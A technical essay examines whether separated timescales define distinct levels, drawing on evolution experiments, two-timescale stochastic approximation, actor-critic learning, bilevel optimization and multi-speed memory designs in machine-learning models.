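Selection at the slow, higher level can also change how fast the lower level works. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports an experiment in which four populations of eight bacterial lineages had to switch repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it. Surviving lineages replaced those that failed. In one population, which went through 80 switches, selection among lineages made a short stretch of DNA mutate about 10,000 times faster, while the mutation rate across the genome didn't change. Once lineages began to use this stretch to switch, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent per switch.

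In a 2025 experiment, Doulcier and colleagues tested how much such a switch benefits a lineage. They took the most successful line from the 2014 study, disabled the switch in some copies, and ran 48 lineages of each kind for ten life cycles in tubes of two widths. In the wide tubes, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the first cycle, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones. Lineages without the switch went extinct much more often at first. In one treatment without it, a new switch evolved that depended on a different DNA-repair gene. But in standard tubes, lineages that kept the switch became somewhat less fit, so continued selection at the upper level didn't guarantee improvement.

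### Transitions as learning

In all these experiments, the experimenters arranged for groups to compete. Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, ask how a new individual could arise without such an arrangement. They compare the relationships among organisms to the connections in a neural network, which can become organized through local changes without a central teacher. They hypothesize that a new individual requires the same kind of structure as a network that learns functions that can't be broken down into separate contributions from each input. One simple example is a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The effect of each input depends on the other, so a network needs an intermediate layer to compute this function.

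Speed matters in this comparison because a connection that changed completely with every signal couldn't store anything about past signals. Relationships among organisms would likewise have to last longer than individual interactions to organize them. The proposal is still a hypothesis about which structures make a transition possible. The bacterial experiments don't test it, because the experimenters imposed the selection among groups.

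*Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) starts from a mathematical identity between selection and Bayesian updating. Under selection, a type's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule has the same form, with probability in place of share and the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness. For example, two types that start at 50 per cent each and have fitnesses of 3 and 1 move to 75 and 25 per cent. Two equally probable hypotheses would move to the same percentages if the evidence were three times as likely under the first as under the second.

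Czégel and colleagues extend the identity to groups, which correspond to higher-level hypotheses in a model with several layers. A transition then corresponds to finding that a model with an extra layer explains the evidence better. The layers differ in their dependencies but not necessarily in speed. The identity therefore supports the claim that transitions create distinct levels, but it gives no reason to define them by a gap between timescales.

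### Which comes first, the gap or the individual?

Much of the gap between the generation times of cells and animals comes from how bodies grow. A colony that reproduces by splitting in half has to double only once before it can split again, whereas an animal with a trillion cells needs at least forty rounds of cell division to grow from an egg. The single-cell bottleneck that protects the animal from cheating cells therefore also makes it reproduce slowly compared with its cells. This part of the gap results from the transition to a new individual, and it can widen as bodies get larger.

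A wider gap gives cheats more time to spread, so large bodies depend more on whatever keeps their cells from competing. The gap threatens a new individual only to the extent that its parts can still gain at the whole's expense. There is much less evidence that a gap causes individuality. The dispersal model shows that an imposed slow cycle can favour traits that help the group, but the 120 bacterial lines that went extinct also had one. They had no way for successful lines to replace failed ones.

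## What does running two coupled learners at different speeds guarantee?

In the bacterial experiments, researchers set the speed of the upper level with a timetable. Engineers who train two programs together have finer control, because they choose how much each program changes at every step. Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the theory of what happens when one program changes much more slowly than the other. It extends the theory of fast and slow variables to programs that learn in separate steps from noisy information.

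### Two noisy learners

Stochastic approximation is a way to find where a function equals zero using only noisy measurements of it. The learner takes a small step in the direction of each measurement. If the steps stay the same size, the learner never settles. For example, if it always moves a tenth of the way towards a noisy measurement of its target's position, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it will keep wandering around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Shrinking the steps over time averages out the noise, but if they shrink too quickly, the learner stops short of the target.

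Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two such learners that affect each other. In a condensed version of the notation of Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, where Δ means the change at step n, they follow the equations

Δx = a(n) · [h(x, y) + M],  Δy = b(n) · [g(x, y) + M′].

Here x is the fast learner and y the slow one. The functions h and g give the average direction of each step, M and M′ are noise, and a and b are the step sizes. The standard result needs these conditions:

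- Each learner's step sizes add up to infinity, so it can travel any distance. Their squares have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of the noise.
- The ratio b(n)/a(n) tends to 0.
- The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squares of x and y. The functions h and g change at a limited rate as x and y change.
- Both x and y stay within some finite range.
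- If we freeze y, x settles at a single stable value λ(y), which changes at a limited rate as y changes.
- If x always equals λ(y), y settles at a single value y* from any starting point.

With probability 1, y then converges to y* and x to λ(y*).

Over a stretch of steps long enough for the fast learner's step sizes to add up to 1, the slow learner's step sizes add up to no more than the largest value of b/a in that stretch. For example, a(n) = n^(−0.6) and b(n) = n^(−0.9) meet the conditions. At step 1,000, the stretch lasts about 63 steps, and the slow learner's step sizes add up to about 0.13. At step 1,000,000, it lasts about 4,000 steps, and they add up to about 0.016. The fast learner therefore has more and more time to settle before its target moves appreciably, and the slow learner's path approaches the one it would follow if x had already converged.

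The ratio b/a in this example is n^(−0.3), which halves whenever the number of steps grows tenfold. It is 0.5 at step 10, 0.13 at step 1,000 and 0.016 at step 1,000,000, so there is no particular step at which two levels appear. The ratio falls far more slowly for another valid pair of step sizes, 1/(n+1) and log(n+2)/(n+2), given by Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*. For that pair, it is still about 0.07 at step 1,000,000 and 0.04 at step one trillion. The theorem applies to both pairs because it concerns the limit, which no real training run reaches.

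Other results deal with how fast the learners converge. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* recommends step sizes that shrink as n^(−2/3) for the fast learner and 1/n for the slow one. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, improved on the best previous rate for the basic method. Taking a thousand times as many steps reduces the mean squared error nearly a thousandfold under the new bound, compared with about a hundredfold under the earlier one. Vidyasagar also proves that x and y stay within a finite range instead of assuming it.

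The requirement that x has a single resting value is harder to meet. When the fast learner is a neural network, its error usually has many minima, and it may settle in any of them. Borkar's 2024 paper covers such cases but reaches a weaker conclusion. For each y there may be several long-run patterns of behaviour for x, and the theory shows only that the slow learner follows one of the paths consistent with them. Predicting which pattern will occur is still an open problem.

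### When equal speeds fail

Two learners don't always need different speeds. Vidyasagar explains that if the coupled system is stable when both run at the same speed, ordinary stochastic approximation with one step size will solve the problem. Some systems, however, are stable only when one learner is slow enough. A simple example, without noise, is

x′ = y − x,  y′ = ε(2y − 3x).

Without x, y would move away from zero. But x follows y, and the term −3x pushes y back. If x follows closely, y′ is close to −εy and both variables shrink to zero. At ε = 1, x lags so far behind that the push comes too late, and both variables oscillate with growing amplitude. They shrink to zero only if ε is below 0.5.

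This example is the strongest support for the claim that a gap in speed matters, but even here convergence doesn't require two distinct levels. When ε exceeds about 0.13, the system's two rates merge into one oscillation, as they did for the learner and its receding target, so for ε between about 0.13 and 0.5 the learners converge without separate fast and slow motions. The learner and its receding target converge at every value of ε because that target doesn't diverge on its own. Whether a pair of learners needs a gap in speed, and how wide it must be, depends on how they affect each other.

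### Actors and critics

The main application is actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The actor is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The critic estimates the current policy's long-run reward, and the actor uses these estimates to improve. The critic usually learns faster than the actor.

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between action A, which earns 1 point, and action B, which earns 2, and each point counts for 10 per cent less with every step of delay. Always choosing A is worth 10 points, always choosing B is worth 20, and choosing B with probability p is worth 10 + 10p. A fast critic keeps its estimate of the value close to 10 + 10p while a slow actor raises p. This resembles policy iteration, a standard method that evaluates a policy fully, improves it, and repeats.

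Bhatnagar and colleagues reversed the speeds, so that the actor learns faster than the critic. In the example, the actor soon chooses B almost every time, while the critic's estimate climbs slowly from 0 towards 20. This resembles value iteration, another standard method, which improves its estimates step by step and always assumes the action that currently looks best. Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that their "critic-actor" algorithm gets as close as desired to the best policy if the limit on the policy's parameters is loose enough. In their experiments, it did about as well as actor-critic, with similar computing effort. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extended the algorithm to larger problems. In its three test environments, critic-actor trained faster than all but one of the other algorithms.

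The critic still evaluates and the actor still chooses when their speeds are reversed, just as the jobs stayed the same with the learner and its receding target. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare the usual arrangement to a game in which the actor leads and the critic follows, so the actor can take the critic's response into account. Reversing the speeds makes the critic the leader. An engineer can therefore choose which component leads by changing two step sizes.

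### Optimizing through another optimizer

Some problems have an inner and an outer part before anyone chooses an algorithm. Bilevel optimization is an optimization problem whose constraint is that another optimization problem has been solved. With x as the inner variable and y as the outer one, the problem is to minimize

F(y) = f(x*(y), y), where x*(y) is the x that minimizes g(x, y).

For example, y could be a setting of a training process, x the network's weights, g the error on the training data and f the error on new data. *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2021) also treats actor-critic learning as a special case, with the critic as the inner learner.

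To minimize F by gradient descent, we need its slope, which includes the effect of y on the inner solution. Using subscripts for partial derivatives, the chain rule gives

F′(y) = f_y + f_x · dx*/dy.

We can find dx*/dy without solving the inner problem again for a slightly different y. At the inner solution, g_x = 0. This holds for every y, so the derivative of g_x along the solution is also zero:

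g_xx · dx*/dy + g_xy = 0, so dx*/dy = −g_xy/g_xx.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

F′(y) = f_y − f_x · g_xy/g_xx.

When x and y each consist of many numbers, g_xx is a matrix, and we multiply by its inverse instead of dividing.

Let the inner loss be g = (x − y)²/2 and the outer loss be f = (x − 1)²/2 + 0.025y². The inner learner moves x towards y. The outer loss is low when x is close to 1 and y is not too large. Since g_xx = 1 and g_xy = −1, dx*/dy = 1. The inner solution is x* = y, so F′(y) = (y − 1) + 0.05y. The best y is therefore 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

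### An unfinished inner loop

This answer assumes the inner learner converges. Suppose instead that it starts at x = 0 and takes only K steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to y, so x reaches cy, where c = 1 − 0.9^K. The outer loss is then (cy − 1)²/2 + 0.025y², which is lowest at y = c/(c² + 0.05).

| Inner steps (K) | Share of the distance covered (c) | Best y | x after K steps | Outer loss if the inner loop later finishes |
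|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.21 | 0.42 | 0.850 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.024 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.024 |

An unfinished inner loop thus changes the problem the outer loop solves. With one inner step, the best y is far too high for a learner that finishes, because it compensates for how little the learner moves x. If we chose y this way and then let the inner learner run on, x would end at 1.67 and the outer loss would be about twelve times the minimum. A second inner step makes this worse, but further steps make it better.

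The answer for a small K is sometimes correct. For example, 1.67 is the right choice if the inner learner will only ever get one step. The simplest form of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning deliberately optimizes the result of a single step for this reason. Similarly, selection on the wasps acted on what each one learned in a day, not on what she might have learned eventually.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem that arises when an outer loop tunes the learning rate, the step size a network uses in training. Judging each learning rate by a full training run takes a lot of computation, so engineers use a much shorter run. Wu and colleagues showed that this favours learning rates that are much too small.

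The bias arises when measurements are noisy and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Reducing the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 cuts the variance caused by noise in the steep direction by about 95 per cent, and most of this reduction comes within 20 steps. But after 500 steps at the lower rate, the learner still has 61 per cent of the distance to cover in the shallow direction, compared with less than 1 per cent at the higher rate.

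In a simulation with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries over part of each previous step). Choosing them to minimize the loss after the next step gave a loss of 63.9 after 250 steps, while optimizing the whole schedule gave 4.25. They also trained a network to recognize handwritten digits for 20,000 steps. Its final training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned for 100 steps than with one tuned for the full 20,000.

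Removing the noise from the simulation eliminated the bias. The example in the table has no noise and only one inner direction, so its error differs in kind. Both errors, however, come from judging an inner loop before it has finished.

Counting updates would again mislead here. A hundred inner steps for each outer step gives an update ratio of 0.01, but at the lower learning rate the shallow direction takes about 1,000 steps to settle. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the learning rate received 100 updates for every 10 steps of regular training. Ranking components by update frequency, as *Nested Learning* does, would make the learning rate the inner component, even though it controls how the weights learn.

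### Learners that move at comparable rates

Chen and colleagues describe roughly three ways to keep an unfinished inner loop from distorting the outer loop's updates. These are running many inner steps before each outer step, shrinking the outer steps relative to the inner ones, and adding a correction to the inner steps. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains that the second method is appealing because it lets both loops run at once instead of making the outer loop wait for the inner one to converge.

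Chen and colleagues proved that none of these measures is necessary for a large class of bilevel problems. Their method alternates ordinary noisy gradient steps on the two variables and shrinks both step sizes at the same rate. Making the average squared gradient of F ten times smaller with this method takes about 100 times as many samples, the same as for a problem with no nesting. Under the best earlier guarantee for a two-timescale method, the same reduction took about 316 times as many samples.

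The improvement came from a better proof. Earlier proofs treated each outer step as a disturbance to the inner learner's target, and controlled it by making the outer steps ever smaller relative to the inner ones. Chen and colleagues noticed that the slope of x*(y) changes smoothly under assumptions that researchers were already making, which let them cancel most of the disturbance against the outer learner's own progress. Their result requires the inner loss to curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which gives it a single minimum. The losses of most neural networks don't meet this condition.

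"Single-timescale" here means that the ratio of the step sizes doesn't shrink to zero, even if it is far from 1. Chen and colleagues also allow several inner steps for each outer step. In their best guarantee for difficult problems, the number of inner steps grows as the fourth power of κ, roughly the ratio between the inner loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. A learner that always moves a thousandth as fast as another therefore counts as single-timescale, whereas Bhatnagar and colleagues' pair, whose ratio is still 0.07 after a million steps but shrinks toward zero, counts as two-timescale. Someone looking for levels would surely put the clearer boundary in the single-timescale pair, where the speeds differ more.

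Guarantees for actor-critic learners that run at comparable speeds have improved quickly. Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, showed that getting ten times closer to the best possible reward takes about 1,000 times as many samples, where earlier results had implied 10,000. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, reduced this to 100, which no algorithm can improve on. They made the critic's estimates less noisy by giving it a form of momentum and a store of recent experience. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports that nobody has shown that two-timescale actor-critic can reach this limit. These are proven guarantees, and the gap between them doesn't show that the two-timescale version learns more slowly in practice.

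Hamza and Chen (2026) obtained nearly the same guarantee under weaker assumptions in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, where ε is the permitted error, not the timescale ratio. They require only that some policy can eventually get from any situation to any other. The program can learn from one continuous run of experience.

Their proof replaces the assumption that the critic has already settled with a condition they call cross-domination. Suppose that after each step, the actor's error is at most 0.9 times its old value plus 0.05 times the critic's old error, and the critic's error is at most 0.8 times its old value plus 0.05 times the actor's old error. Adding these bounds shows that the total error is at most 0.95 times the actor's old error plus 0.85 times the critic's, so it shrinks by at least 5 per cent at every step, even though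 neither learner waits for the other. If the 0.05 in both bounds were 0.15, the total could grow.

This proof still requires the actor's step size to be below some fixed fraction of the critic's, and the fraction depends on the problem. But a wider gap is not always better. For a given actor step size, halving the actor-to-critic ratio doubles the critic's step size, which makes the critic noisier and quadruples the noise term in Hamza and Chen's bound.

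### Is the gap in the proof, the algorithm or the problem?

Some timescale gaps are there mainly to make the mathematics easier. *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) explains that separate timescales make it possible to analyse the actor and the critic one at a time. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues say that engineers rarely use separate timescales in practice. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) points out that in many practical algorithms, the actor's step size doesn't shrink to zero. A two-timescale proof about an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the programs people run learn at two speeds.

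Other gaps in speed are a practical precaution. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* still describes the separation as fundamental to keeping the updates stable. The example that converged only for ε below 0.5 shows how this can be true. An engineer who doesn't know the threshold can let the ratio shrink towards zero, since it will eventually fall below any threshold.

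The threshold for the speed ratio depends on the problem. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (Lee, Kwon and Kwon, 2026) calculates how much faster the inner learner should move in several kinds of nested problem. For minimax problems, where the inner learner maximizes the same function that the outer one minimizes, Lee and colleagues prove convergence if the inner learner's speed setting is at least 1.25(L/μ)² times the outer one's. Here μ is the least curvature of the inner problem, and L measures how strongly the inner variable affects the outer learner's gradient. A flatter inner problem requires a larger ratio because its learner takes longer to settle.

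They tested a similar rule on a bilevel problem in which the outer loop learns which training examples to trust. Weakening a term that keeps the inner loss curved, from 0.05 to 0.02, should widen the required speed gap by a factor of 6.25. The measured factors were between 5.8 and 6.0.

These thresholds are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, the equations x′ = y − x and y′ = ε(2y − 3x) describe a minimax problem for the function 3xy − 1.5x² − y². Lee and colleagues' rule guarantees convergence for ε up to about 0.27, but the system converges for any ε below 0.5.

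A problem can also be nested without needing any gap. In the earlier bilevel example, let x continue from where it was instead of restarting at 0, and let y follow the formula for F′(y) with the current x in place of the inner solution. If both learners run at the same speed,

x′ = −(x − y),  y′ = −(x − 1 + 0.05y).

Both variables settle at 0.952, the correct answer, through a damped oscillation with a single shared rate. Multiplying the second equation by any positive ε changes the path they take, but they still settle at 0.952. The system is nested because of the term x − 1, which is part of y's gradient only because y affects the inner solution. If we remove that term, y falls to 0 and x follows it, however slowly y moves.

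## Does meta-learning have distinct levels or a continuum of speeds?

Early meta-learning systems had two clearly different speeds. In a fast-weight network, an idea from the 1980s, a slow network learns over the whole of training. As it reads a sequence, it also writes to another set of weights that serve as short-term memory. Behrouz and colleagues give the basic rule for this memory, M, as

M_t = M_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

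where the slow network computes a key k and a value v from each input. Multiplying M by a query retrieves what it stored. For example, if an empty memory stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under the key (0, 1), it becomes (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. Each write is also a step of gradient descent on a simple score, −v·(Mk), so the fast process counts as an optimizer in the broad sense.

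In 2016, two teams, led by Jane Wang at DeepMind and Yan Duan at Berkeley and OpenAI, used a similar division in reinforcement learning. Each trained a recurrent network, which carries its activity over from one step to the next, on many related tasks. The network's inputs included its own recent actions and rewards. Its weights changed slowly across tasks but could stay fixed within a new task, because changes in the network's activity were enough to improve its choices. A single division between slow and fast learning fits systems like these well, but many current systems have more than two speeds.

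### Ordering components by update frequency

Behrouz and colleagues' ordering by update frequency is the fullest current account of such systems. It ranks components by how often they update per data point. If two components, A and B, update equally often, A is faster when computing B's state at time t requires A's state at time t. If neither is faster, they share a level. The definition doesn't require a minimum gap, so components that update every 100 and every 101 tokens are on different levels, just like components that update every token and every million tokens. A level here is a distinct frequency, whereas a level in Simon's building was a cluster of rates separated from other rates by a gap.

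Behrouz and colleagues describe a Transformer, the usual design for language models, as having two extreme frequencies. Its MLP blocks, which process each token separately and store much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of zero because their weights don't change during use. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, has a frequency of infinity. For each query, it computes a weighted average of the stored values,

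m = Σ s_i v_i / Σ s_i,

where s_i measures how well key i matches the query. This average is exactly the m that minimizes Σ s_i (v_i − m)². If the stored values are 3 and 5 and their weights are 3 and 1, attention returns 3.5 without taking any steps towards it. In terms of Tikhonov's theorem, it is a fast variable that is always at its settled value. But infinity isn't really a count of updates, since attention produces one answer per token. It reflects how completely attention solves its small problem, not how often it does so.

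The same component can also be updated at either speed. Behrouz and colleagues compare an MLP block with a fast-weight memory whose starting values come from training. In the simplest case, both multiply their input by a matrix, and the only difference is whether the matrix changes as the model processes its input.

### Why momentum counts as a level

The rule for breaking ties has a surprising consequence for ordinary training. With momentum, each update has two parts:

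m_{t+1} = βm_t − ηg_t,  W_{t+1} = W_t + m_{t+1}.

Here W is the weights, g_t is the gradient at W_t, η is the learning rate and β is the fraction of the previous step that carries over. The momentum m and the weights update equally often, but the new weights depend on the new momentum, so momentum counts as the faster, inner level. Behrouz and colleagues add that momentum has its own objective, because its update is a gradient step on a score that is higher when momentum points against recent gradients.

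They explain in a footnote that their levels are nested procedures, whereas classical multilevel optimization nests the problems themselves. This distinction matters for the timescale proposal. In bilevel optimization, the outer problem contains the solution of the inner one. Training with momentum ultimately minimizes only one loss, and if that loss has a single minimum, the weights settle there with or without momentum.

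Momentum doesn't always have a speed of its own either. Suppose the loss is hW²/2, where h is its curvature. The factors r by which the system's motions shrink at each step satisfy

r² − (1 + β − ηh)r + β = 0.

With β = 0.9 and ηh = 0.001, the factors are 0.989 and 0.910, so one motion shrinks by about 1 per cent per step and the other by 9 per cent. The two merge into a single oscillation when ηh is between about 0.0026 and 3.797, and training becomes unstable at 3.8. A network's loss is steeper in some directions than in others, so the same momentum term can be a separate fast process in a shallow direction and part of a shared oscillation in a steeper one.

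The opposite mismatch occurs in Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps a running average of gradients and another of their squares. Behrouz and colleagues place the two averages on the same level because both update at every step and neither is computed from the other's current value. But with Adam's usual settings, the average of gradients covers roughly the last 10 steps and the average of squares roughly the last 1,000. Their ordering therefore groups two averages whose timescales differ a hundredfold, even though it separates momentum from weights where both have the same rate.

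The tie-break also depends on how we number the steps. If we write n_t for the momentum that moves the weights from W_t to W_{t+1}, the equations become

W_{t+1} = W_t + n_t,  n_{t+1} = βn_t − ηg_{t+1}.

The weights pass through the same values as before, but now the new momentum depends on the new weights, so the weights count as faster. Behrouz and colleagues could rule this out by numbering each state according to the last data point it used, which is a sensible convention but is unrelated to speed.

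### A spectrum of memories

Behrouz and colleagues also use their account to design new models. Their continuum memory system replaces a Transformer's MLP block with a chain of blocks, each of which updates after its own number of tokens. Frequently updated blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have stored. The information they lose may survive in slower blocks, which keep it for longer. In some versions, a slower level sets the blocks' starting values, which gives the fast blocks a way to recover what they lost.

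Despite its name, the system has a finite set of update frequencies, chosen by its designers. Suppose four blocks update every 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. If we treat each block as a filter of the kind described for ecological hierarchies, it lets through about 24 per cent of a fluctuation four times as fast as itself, but only 1.6 per cent of one 64 times as fast. The fastest and slowest blocks are therefore well separated, but neighbouring blocks are not, so there is no best place to divide the chain in two.

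The most direct test of extra levels was a translation task. The models received material on Manchu and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, in their context and then translated phrases into English. When the models learned one language at a time, versions with one, two or three extra levels matched or outperformed ordinary in-context learning. When they learned the two languages in sequence, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains, and performance improved as levels were added. The version with three extra levels almost matched the scores of ordinary in-context learning on each language separately.

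Extra levels also helped the models find several items hidden in a long text and answer questions about research papers and fictional patients' records. The effect of the spacing was less clear. Behrouz and colleagues report that performance fell when the slowest block updated more often, which they attribute to a less persistent memory. But settings of 512 and about 2,000 for the slowest block, a fourfold difference, gave similar results.

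Other results suggest a modest benefit. In 18 comparisons on hidden-item tests, a Transformer with the continuum memory did better than an ordinary one in 11, worse in 6 and equally well in 1. Most margins were small, except on the easiest test, where it scored 100 per cent at every length and the ordinary Transformer scored between 76 and 89. Removing the continuum memory from Hope, the full design, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.24 to 13.04 and lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1 to 57.3 per cent.

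Moving a single component to the slowest level could hurt performance more. When Behrouz and colleagues moved the part of Hope that computes values to that level, perplexity rose to 13.90 and accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent. Moving the part that computes queries slightly improved perplexity, to 12.19, but reduced accuracy to 57.4 per cent. Performance therefore depends on which components adapt quickly as well as on how many speeds there are.

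These experiments show that several speeds can be useful, but each extra level also gives the model more weights that adapt during use. To isolate the effect of speed, we could compare Hope with a model that has the same number of adaptable blocks, all updating at the same rate.

### Training that continues during use

A related approach, test-time training, keeps adjusting some of a model's weights as it processes text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a gradient step after about every thousand tokens, using its error in predicting those tokens. These steps change only MLP layers in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a fixed MLP layer that preserves knowledge from training. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, so the model can retain older information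 only in its weights.

The model therefore has three speeds when reading a 128,000-token text. Its attention processes each new token, its adaptable weights change about 128 times, and its other weights stay fixed. The gap between the first two speeds is limited, because if the adaptable weights updated less often than every 8,000 tokens, attention would lose some tokens before the weights could store them. Tandon and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small model that had no attention and updated every 16 tokens. Its predictions got worse within each group of 16 as it missed more of the preceding text.

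One experiment separates speed from nesting. Two small models without attention took a gradient step after every token. Ordinary training had set the first model's starting weights, W_0, by minimizing the average of ℓ_t(W_0), the error on token t without any updates. An outer loop had set the second model's starting weights by minimizing the average of ℓ_t(W_{t−1}), the error on token t after the updates from earlier tokens. The first model did only slightly better than one that never updated, while the second did almost as well as a model with full attention. Both had the same update frequencies, so the second model's advantage came from an outer problem that took the inner updates into account.

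The adaptable weights belong to both loops. Their starting values change slowly over training. As the model reads, the weights move quickly away from those values, then return to them afterwards. We can assign the starting values to one level and the temporary changes to another, but the weights themselves don't belong to a single level. In larger tests, models with three billion weights used longer texts about as well as Transformers with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

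In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review dozens of such systems and conclude that updates on several timescales blur the boundary between training and use. They classify how long a memory lasts separately from when it updates. A Transformer's store of earlier tokens and the internal state of Mamba, a recurrent model, both change at every token, so update frequency can't distinguish them. Zhoubian and colleagues call the first short-term memory and the second long-term because Mamba compresses a long history into a state of fixed size.

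In other systems they review, a measure of surprise or uncertainty determines whether the memory changes. Like Ashby's step-functions, such a memory has no fixed frequency of change. It might change often during an unfamiliar text and hardly ever during a repetitive one.

Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, propose a memory outside the language model, in the form of a network of links between concepts. Each link has a fast strength f and a slow strength s, which follow

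f′ = −f/τ_f + C(s − f) + I,  s′ = −s/τ_s + C(f − s).

The input I is positive when both concepts appear in the same document. The fast strength then rises at once and soon fades, but repeated appearances gradually raise the slow strength, which keeps the fast one from disappearing. Only the fast strength affects what the system retrieves. The design is at an early stage and still needs a full evaluation.

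Under these equations, coupling can narrow a gap that a designer intended. If τ_f is 10, τ_s is 1,000 and C is 0.02, the strengths would decay at rates of 0.1 and 0.001 on their own, a ratio of 100. The coupled pair decays at rates of about 0.124 and 0.017, a ratio of about 7. The slow strength always fades faster with the link than without it, because it keeps losing strength to the fast one. Pattichis and Dovrolis instead expect a linked pair to fade more slowly than either strength would alone.

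There is also only one optimization problem here. Both strengths move downhill on the same score,

f²/(2τ_f) + s²/(2τ_s) + C(f − s)²/2 − If,

so the memory has two timescales without an inner problem and an outer one.

### Loops that all update at every step

The reverse case, in which one learner tunes another at the same update frequency, is hypergradient descent. Baydin and colleagues (2018) used it to adjust a network's step size during training. If the weights take the step θ_t = θ_{t−1} − αg_{t−1}, the chain rule gives the effect of the step size α on the new loss:

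dL(θ_t)/dα = −g_t · g_{t−1}.

The method therefore adds κ(g_t · g_{t−1}) to the step size α after each step, where κ is a small constant. The step size grows when successive gradients point in similar directions and shrinks when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the loss is θ²/2, the weight θ starts at 10, its step size α is 0.1 and κ is 0.0001. The first step takes θ to 9. The gradients before and after this step are 10 and 9, so α rises by 0.0001 × 10 × 9 = 0.009, to 0.109. The weight has changed by 10 per cent and its step size by 9 per cent, so the two change at nearly the same relative speed. If θ starts at 1 instead, it still changes by 10 per cent, but α changes by only 0.09 per cent. The gap between their relative speeds therefore widens as training approaches the minimum, even though the method and its settings stay the same.

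The tie-break in Behrouz and colleagues' ordering makes α the inner component because each new weight depends on the current α. This reverses the usual order of the loops, as with the learning rate in Wu and colleagues' test, and here the speeds don't determine which component is inner.

Chandra and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to towers of optimizers. The constant κ is itself a step size, so gradient descent can tune it too. The rule adds a small multiple of h_t h_{t−1} to κ, where h_t = g_t · g_{t−1}. That multiple is another step size, which a further optimizer can tune, and so on. They found that taller towers were less sensitive to the initial values an engineer chose.

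Every optimizer in such a tower updates at every step, so update frequency alone would put them all on one level. But each optimizer adjusts the one below it, so the order of dependence is still clear. Whether the tower also has well-separated timescales depends on its settings and can change during training.

Self-modifying networks don't have even this chain. In a design by Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), a network's weights determine how all of those same weights change. We can't divide them into a part that learns and a part that controls the learning, because every weight does both. No fixed learning algorithm above the network improves how it learns. Instead, the method gives more computing time to versions of the network that perform better.

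Some combinations of weights in such a network might still settle quickly while others change slowly, and we could find them from the network's equations, just as we found the slow and fast combinations of two equally fast learners. For self-modifying systems, relaxation rates may therefore be a better guide to levels than any ranking of components. The allocation of computing time is also still a selection process outside the network, so removing the meta-optimizer doesn't remove all outside influence on the weights.

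Hope is less radical because it keeps a conventional boundary between training and use. An outer loop trains its memories' starting values. As the model reads, the memories modify themselves, generating their own targets, learning rates and rates of forgetting, but the part that computes queries doesn't adapt.

Dependence between loops therefore gives meta-learning distinct levels in most of these systems, whatever their speeds, though not in a fully self-modifying one.

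### Which speed does the learning?

Even a clear gap between timescales doesn't determine which process solves the task. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested an idea from biology. Evolution tends to fix a trait in the genes when conditions are stable, but favours plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits, when conditions vary and reliable cues are available. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only when they detect chemicals from predators. Ku and colleagues predicted that Transformers would likewise store stable tasks in their weights and use the context for changeable ones.

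One of Ku and colleagues' tasks used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden true label of 0 or 1. Each prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which matched the character in the question. The model could copy the label from the prompt or use the one stored in its weights. Ku and colleagues varied how often the true labels flipped during training and how often the prompt's labels were correct. They then tested which source the model used when the prompt contradicted the current true labels. In the other task, the model was given ten points from a sine wave and predicted another, while the wave's height and phase varied over training.

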